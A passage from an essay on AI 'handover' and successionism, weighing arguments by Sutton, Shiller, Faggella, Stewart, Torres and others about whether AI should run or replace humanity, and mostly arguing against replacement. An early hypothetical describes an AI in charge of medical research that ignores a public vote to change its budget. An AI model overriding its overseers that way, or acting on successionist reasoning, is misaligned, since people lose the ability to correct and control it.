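Humanity has occasionally managed all four. In the campaign against smallpox, governments agreed on a goal through the World Health Organization. Health workers looked for outbreaks, decided whom to vaccinate and vaccinated them, and they had enough vaccine to cope with setbacks. The United States and the Soviet Union both supported the campaign during the Cold War, and in 1980 the organisation declared the disease eradicated.

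An AI might run such a campaign better than people could. Suppose it does so well that governments put it in charge of all medical research, and it cures one disease after another. Years later, people vote to spend some of the money on schools, but no official knows how to change the AI's budget, and the AI ignores the vote. People are still getting the cures they asked for, but they can no longer choose something else.

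Humanity as a whole already sets few goals, so AI can't take away much control at that level. People have more control to lose in their countries, towns and families. Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control of small things without losing control of large ones. For example, a city that lets AI time its traffic lights can still decide to ban cars.

One weakness of the definition is that people can adjust their goals to what they can get. Chin and colleagues don't count goals that are certain to be achieved, which excludes people who want only what AI would give them anyway. People who have given up ambitions that AI made unattainable, and now reliably achieve smaller ones, are a harder case.

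### Handing over control on purpose

Some people would deliberately give up humanity's ability to set its own goals. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco's AI world see "handover", in which a benevolent AI directs humanity's future, as one of the better outcomes. An employee of a large AI company told her that he didn't prefer permanent human disempowerment, but that it was much better than everyone dying. She had lived in the city for only three weeks, so her conversations don't show how common the view is. The view also appears in print in *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, which she describes as the most concrete account of handover.

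As Teslo understands him, the blogger Scott Alexander favours a version in which people first become convinced that a godlike AI is fully aligned, meaning it wants what is good for them, and then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. She asks how anyone could know the AI was aligned, what democracy would mean afterwards, and when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement.

The best argument for handover is that if an AI were wiser and better than people in every respect, a human veto could only make its decisions worse. This assumes that only the quality of the decisions matters. People may also care about deciding for themselves, as parents often do when they turn down good advice about their children. An AI acting for people's good would have to take this into account, and might return many decisions to them.

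Whether handover is compatible with coexistence depends largely on whether people could revoke it. A patient can change doctors, and shareholders can replace a board. But people who had handed everything to a godlike AI could take it back only if the AI let them, so they would again depend on its goodwill.

A more cautious law might let AI run a country's hospitals for five years at a time, provided enough doctors and managers stayed in practice to take over if voters chose not to renew the arrangement. Keeping those people trained for work that AI normally did would be expensive. A government short of money would be tempted to cut the training first, and patients might notice no difference until voters wanted people to run the hospitals again.

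## Would it be wrong for AI to replace humanity?

Some people would go further than handover and let AI take humanity's place. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that AI should remain a tool, the organiser told him that most people in the room disagreed. Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel that it would be okay if no humans survived. He said that AI systems had learned from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

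This is successionism in an extreme form. Even a correct account of evolution couldn't justify it, so successionists need arguments about value.

### AI as humanity's offspring

Richard Sutton, who received computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, in 2025, has given talks in favour of AI succeeding humanity. According to Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he thinks this is inevitable, that AIs may "displace us from existence", and that people should not resist. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AIs to children and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he said he didn't think there was anything sacred about human DNA.

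Parents have no such button, but they do stop a child who is attacking someone, and the police do so once the child has grown up. Children normally take over by outliving their parents. An heir has a claim to the house when its owner dies, but no right to hasten the death. Killing people is wrong because they want to live and have lives worth living, which would be just as true if they were made of silicon and had no DNA.

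Sutton also told a journalist, in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), that humanity's understanding, intelligence and consciousness could go on without "meat humans". This is a better argument than saying only that AI descends from humanity, because he says what he wants to preserve. Nuclear missiles also descend from centuries of human science, and nobody would call a planet full of them a continuation of humanity. But AIs might inherit human mathematics without friendship, music or jokes, and whether they would be conscious is an open question.

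In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton gave four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He allows that the successors may be augmented humans instead of AIs. His last reason, that intelligence brings power, is the weakest. The most intelligent people don't run most countries or own most of the land, because power also depends on numbers, laws and who controls the weapons. Even if Sutton's forecast is right, it doesn't follow that people should welcome the result, just as murder is still wrong even though everyone eventually dies.

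Effective accelerationism, a movement that began in 2022, also goes from predicting an outcome to approving of it. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, Vox reports. Even if evolution had such a drive, the outcome might not be good. Physicists expect the stars to burn out, but that isn't a reason to make it happen sooner.

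### Better lives in place of human ones

The philosopher Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) argues that people should engineer their own extinction so that the planet's resources can go to artificial beings. He bases this on a moral premise rather than on descent or destiny: if people can give future generations a much better world at a small sacrifice to themselves, they have a strong moral reason to do so. People may before long be able to design artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including beings whose lives would go far better than human lives. Those beings would need resources that future humans would otherwise use.

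One reply, which is at most part of the answer, is that nobody misses out by never being created. A couple who decide not to have a child, for example, don't wrong that child. But how well future beings live also seems to matter, even when a different choice would have meant different beings. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit set out a puzzle that suggests this. Suppose a government uses up the country's natural resources. Its policy also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations nobody alive would have existed under a better policy. These people live badly, but none of them is worse off than they would otherwise have been. Most people still think the policy was wrong.

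A better reply is to accept that the lives of artificial beings would count, and to ask why humans would have to disappear. Suppose there are 100 units of resources. Humans turn each one into 1 unit of wellbeing, while AIs turn each one into 10 units if they can feel and 0 if they can't.

| Who uses the resources | Total wellbeing if AIs can feel | Total wellbeing if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| Humans alone | 100 | 100 |
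| Both, with humans using 1% | 991 | 1 |
| AIs alone | 1,000 | 0 |

If AIs can feel, getting rid of humans would raise total wellbeing by less than 1%. Someone who cared only about expected total wellbeing would still choose AIs alone if he thought there was more than a 10% chance that they can feel. In a civilisation that used most of the sun's energy, the human share could be far below 1%, which would make the gain even smaller. Shiller's premise therefore supports creating AIs with good lives much more strongly than it supports ending human lives.

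The last column should also worry people who favour coexistence, because giving 99% of everything to AIs that feel nothing would waste nearly all of it. It would make sense to find out first whether AIs can feel. If civilisation can last a billion years, taking a thousand years to find out would use only a millionth of that time.

The worst outcome would be the society that the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined in *Superintelligence* (2014), with technology more advanced than any today but no conscious beings left to enjoy it. He called it "a Disneyland without children". Competition could produce such a society without anyone choosing it. If conscious experience used computing power and added nothing to a system's output, firms that ran unconscious systems would have lower costs and drive out their competitors. The economy would keep growing, and the loss of consciousness would not appear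 in ordinary statistics.

### The charge of speciesism

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly accused Elon Musk of speciesism for wanting to protect humans from digital minds. Max Tegmark, who heard them argue at a party, described the exchange in *Life 3.0*, and Musk has since told the story himself. Page's side is therefore known mainly through other people.

The charge of speciesism comes from the debate about animals. A speciesist gives a pig's pain less weight than a human's equal pain simply because the pig isn't human. By the same reasoning, if an AI could suffer, it would be wrong to ignore its suffering just because it runs on silicon, and Page's charge would be fair against anyone who did.

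But we can give weight to the interests of AIs without ignoring people's. Someone who stops eating pigs for moral reasons doesn't have to hand over the farm to them. And if greater intelligence gave AIs a right to replace humanity, it would also give more intelligent people a right to replace less intelligent people, which hardly anyone believes.

People may also be entitled to care about humanity in particular. In his essay *The Human Prejudice*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without humans. He thought the question for a person in that position would be which side they were on. In a related argument in Vox, Samuel says that value is always value to someone, that "we're valuable to us", and that there is no cosmic vantage point from which humanity could count as worthless.

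Samuel's point works well against Verdon, who appeals to what the universe wants, but less well against Shiller, because an AI that enjoyed its life would also be someone whose life was valuable to it. She can still reply to Shiller that humans already exist. The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that people have reason to keep an existing valuable thing even when they could exchange it for a somewhat better one. Parents, for example, don't want to swap their daughter for a cleverer girl, even if they recognize that the other girl is cleverer.

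Partiality has limits, though. A father may spend his savings on his own daughter instead of a stranger's, but he may not take the stranger's kidney for her. Similarly, loyalty to humanity can justify refusing to be replaced, but it can't justify tormenting AIs that can feel.

### What would make a successor worthy

Dan Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, thinks AI should replace humanity only if it is a "worthy successor". He defines this as an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. His two main criteria are that it must be conscious and that it must be able to keep developing new powers and exploring what is possible. At the symposium, Vox reports, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further and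 have experiences better than any human's, he asked, shouldn't people let it?

Faggella's torch image is an argument for creating conscious AI, if that is possible, but it gives no reason for humanity to end, because a torch can light another torch and go on burning.

Faggella's criteria are also hard to apply, and they omit concern for others. AI systems learn from human descriptions of feelings, so a system might describe joy convincingly without feeling any, and researchers have no agreed test to tell the difference. The second criterion concerns power and growth, which conquering empires have also had. An AI that felt intense bliss, kept expanding and cared about nobody else would meet both criteria. Faggella's standard is still stricter than Sutton's position, because it would rule out rushing to build a successor that nobody knew to be conscious.

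In *The human biological advantage over AI* (2024; published in *AI & Society* in 2025), Stewart argues that no AI could qualify to replace humanity. He accepts that AI may surpass people at almost everything and even become self-aware. But people have a central nervous system, through which they feel fear, grief and love in the whole body. He argues that they can understand what their actions do to others because they know what suffering is like, and that ethics depends on this understanding. In his view, an AI could only imitate empathy, as psychopaths do, and might stop as soon as it calculated that something else was better. He thinks nobody could build a substitute for the nervous system, because anything so complex can only be reproduced by growing it from an embryo.

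The comparison with psychopaths weakens this argument, because psychopaths have a central nervous system. Having one is therefore not enough for ethics, and Stewart doesn't show that it is necessary. Copying every molecule of a body may well be infeasible, but an AI might not need such a copy to feel, just as an artificial heart pumps blood without copying heart cells. Nobody knows which features of the nervous system produce feeling, or therefore how much of it an AI would need.

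Stewart also claims that erasing a conscious AI would not be immoral, because it couldn't truly understand death. Newborn babies don't understand death either, and killing them is wrong, so Page's charge of speciesism seems fair here. Stewart even makes the accelerationists' mistake in reverse. Evolution's direction gives humans no more right to rule than it gives machines, but he writes that the universe has invested more than three billion years in human abilities and has a rightful destiny for people to fulfil.

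His best point is that people's concern for each other is unreliable but changes slowly, while someone could rewrite an AI's values overnight. This is a good reason not to give AI power that people could never take back, whether or not the AI can feel.

David Shapiro, a writer on AI, used to hold the successionist view and has explained why he gave it up. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, still expects machines to surpass people in every ability that matters. But he gives three reasons for thinking that they won't or shouldn't replace us:

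- **Incentives.** People want to survive, so no investor will pay for a replacement for humanity.
- **Self-preservation.** People who can redesign their bodies may choose to be healthier and more beautiful humans instead of leaving the human form behind.
- **Authority.** To conclude that people should step aside, Faggella would need to show that humanity is inferior, unworthy of preservation and beyond redemption, and Shapiro asks who is entitled to judge that.

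The first reason is weak, because investors could bring about a replacement without setting out to fund one, by paying for a cheaper accountant, then a cheaper engineer, and so on. Shapiro considers this possibility but says only that it doesn't convince him. The second is a reasonable guess about some people. The third is the most persuasive, particularly his remark that being superior doesn't entitle anyone to take over.

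### Who could agree to it

Even if replacing humanity would be good, it would be wrong for anyone to impose it without the right to do so. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Jacobin that Page and Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thinks this should be a crime. Adults can accept a risk of death for themselves, as mountaineers do, but nobody has the authority to accept extinction on behalf of eight billion people.

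A vote wouldn't give anyone that authority. If 60% of a town voted to take an experimental drug, the other 40% could still refuse it. Governments do impose some risks on people who voted against them, for example by building airports and chemical plants. But people who live near a chemical plant can sue its owners, vote out the government or move away, and if the plant proves too dangerous, someone can close it. None of this would be possible after extinction.

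Successionists could reply that unborn AIs haven't agreed to be kept out of existence either. That's true, but people who die to make room for AIs lose everything they have, while not creating someone takes nothing away from them.

### Voluntary decline, transformation and killing

Humanity could end because people stopped having children, because they changed into something else, or because AI killed them. An argument that holds for one of these cases may not hold for the others.

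Shiller's argument fits voluntary decline best, since it assumes little harm to existing people. If everyone freely chose to have no children, nobody would be murdered or have their wishes about their own family overruled. The last generation would still suffer without anyone to care for them, though robots might do that. The bigger problem is that a truly voluntary decline probably wouldn't end humanity. If 99% of people stopped having children, about 80 million would still have them. If their descendants felt the same way and grew in number by 1% a year, there would be eight billion people again after about 460 years. Ending humanity would require someone to stop those families from having children, and the decline would no longer be voluntary.

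The argument from continuity is strongest when applied to transformation. A woman who replaces her failing memory with an implant may still be there afterwards to enjoy the result and say whether she likes it. Samuel opposes succession but doesn't want to freeze the species as it is. She points out in Vox that people have always changed, and that farming altered the shape of human jaws. She therefore thinks it isn't enough to say, as Pope Leo has, that technology should treat disease but not enhance people.

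Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has presented transformation as an alternative to being replaced. According to The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, he wrote in 2017 that humans could either start digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it. The article raises the question of who would get to merge and who would own the computers that ran the merged minds. A biologist at the New York symposium told Samuel that only a select group would make it through the change. Everyone else would be left out of the transformation and might be neglected or killed, and the consent of the people who merged would not excuse that.

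These arguments give the least support to replacing humanity by killing people. Shiller's argument works only if replacement does little harm to existing people, and death is a serious harm. Under the argument from continuity, the victims' only consolation is that something else will carry on. And someone who opposes speciesism because all suffering matters would have to count the suffering of the people killed.

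### The dispute over the word "successionism"

In October 2026, the philosopher Émile Torres objected in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* to how journalists and critics were using the term, naming Samuel's article and an essay by the statistician Olle Häggström as examples. Samuel defines successionists as people who want to hand the world over to AI even if humans go extinct. Torres thinks this definition hides a larger group, who reject replacement by separate machines but want to turn themselves into digital beings who would then take over.

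Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and divides the plan into two steps, first creating or becoming a new species and then replacing humanity with it. People who want only the first step hold what Torres calls the coexistence view, and people who want both hold the replacement view. Torres thinks coexistence would fail in practice, because the new beings would have no use for ordinary humans and would want the resources humans use up.

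The distinction is useful, and Torres is right that a definition limited to separate machines leaves out many people who expect ordinary humans to disappear. But Torres goes too far in treating a predicted result as part of what someone supports. Torres's examples include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that AI might make it possible to modify human biology or run human minds as software, and that this carries risks. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say that humans should die out. A person can support a technology and wrongly believe that ordinary humans will survive it, without wanting them to disappear.

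The prediction is also less certain than Torres suggests. People support pensioners partly because they care about them, and transformed humans might still have parents, friends or children who had chosen to stay as they were. That could protect ordinary humans for a generation or two, but it would be a weak guarantee after a thousand years. In *The penalty of Adams*, Ćirković (2026) objects more generally to a "false symmetry" between antihumanism and transhumanism, the movement to improve humans through technology.

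It can be hard to tell whether someone supports replacing humanity with AI. Musk, for example, hoped in 2014 that humans were not just the boot loader for digital superintelligence, but on 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great "success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). The AI critic Gary Marcus took this to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. That may be what Musk meant, but he didn't say in the post what should happen to the people left on earth.

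### How common the view is

There appears to be no representative survey of how many people or AI researchers want AI to replace humanity. Samuel calls successionism highly influential and "not a fringe view", and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the symposium. But Carson attended and disagreed, so attendance doesn't show support, and guests at an invitation-only event on worthy successors are not a representative sample of AI researchers or the public. Faggella told Carson that it was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. Shapiro describes the movement as growing but still small.

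Some industry leaders reject even the milder idea of handover. In November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people "should not be okay" with handing society over to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A good survey would need to ask separately about voluntary decline, transformation and killing, because someone might accept the first but be horrified by the last.

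*The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) suggests why successionism may spread. People who work on AI or follow it closely find its risks painful to think about, so it is a relief to believe that humanity's replacement would be heroic, desirable or at least inevitable. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that successionism is false, and believing that AI will never amount to much can also be a relief.

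The arguments are easier to study than the number of people who accept them. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Two people then checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and neither had reservations about 196 of them.

The study groups 36 of the arguments under the question of whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. It counts 20 as optimistic and 16 as pessimistic. These are the most relevant:

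| Argument | How the study counts it | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI could protect people from threats such as nuclear war and engineered diseases | Optimistic | 5 |
| AI could carry life from earth and humanity's legacy into space, even if humans die | Optimistic | 4 |
| AI will make humans obsolete and become the successor species | Pessimistic | 6 |
| If no conscious beings were left, nothing would have value | Pessimistic | 2 |
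| Machines will outlast humans because they can hibernate and repair themselves | Pessimistic | 2 |

Podcast guests aren't a random sample either, so the numbers don't measure how popular each argument is among researchers. They do show that "optimistic" can describe very different hopes. The first argument is about keeping people alive, but someone could accept the second and still expect every human to die.

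Koçak and colleagues find that people in the debate about existential risk disagree mostly about causes and forecasts, which account for about 40% and 26% of the basic disagreements. Values account for only 11%. Succession is a small part of that debate and may be an exception. The second and fifth arguments in the table contain nearly the same forecast, that sturdy machines will survive in space after fragile humans are gone. One group of speakers finds this hopeful and the other finds it bleak, and better evidence about how long machines can last in space wouldn't bring them closer to agreement.
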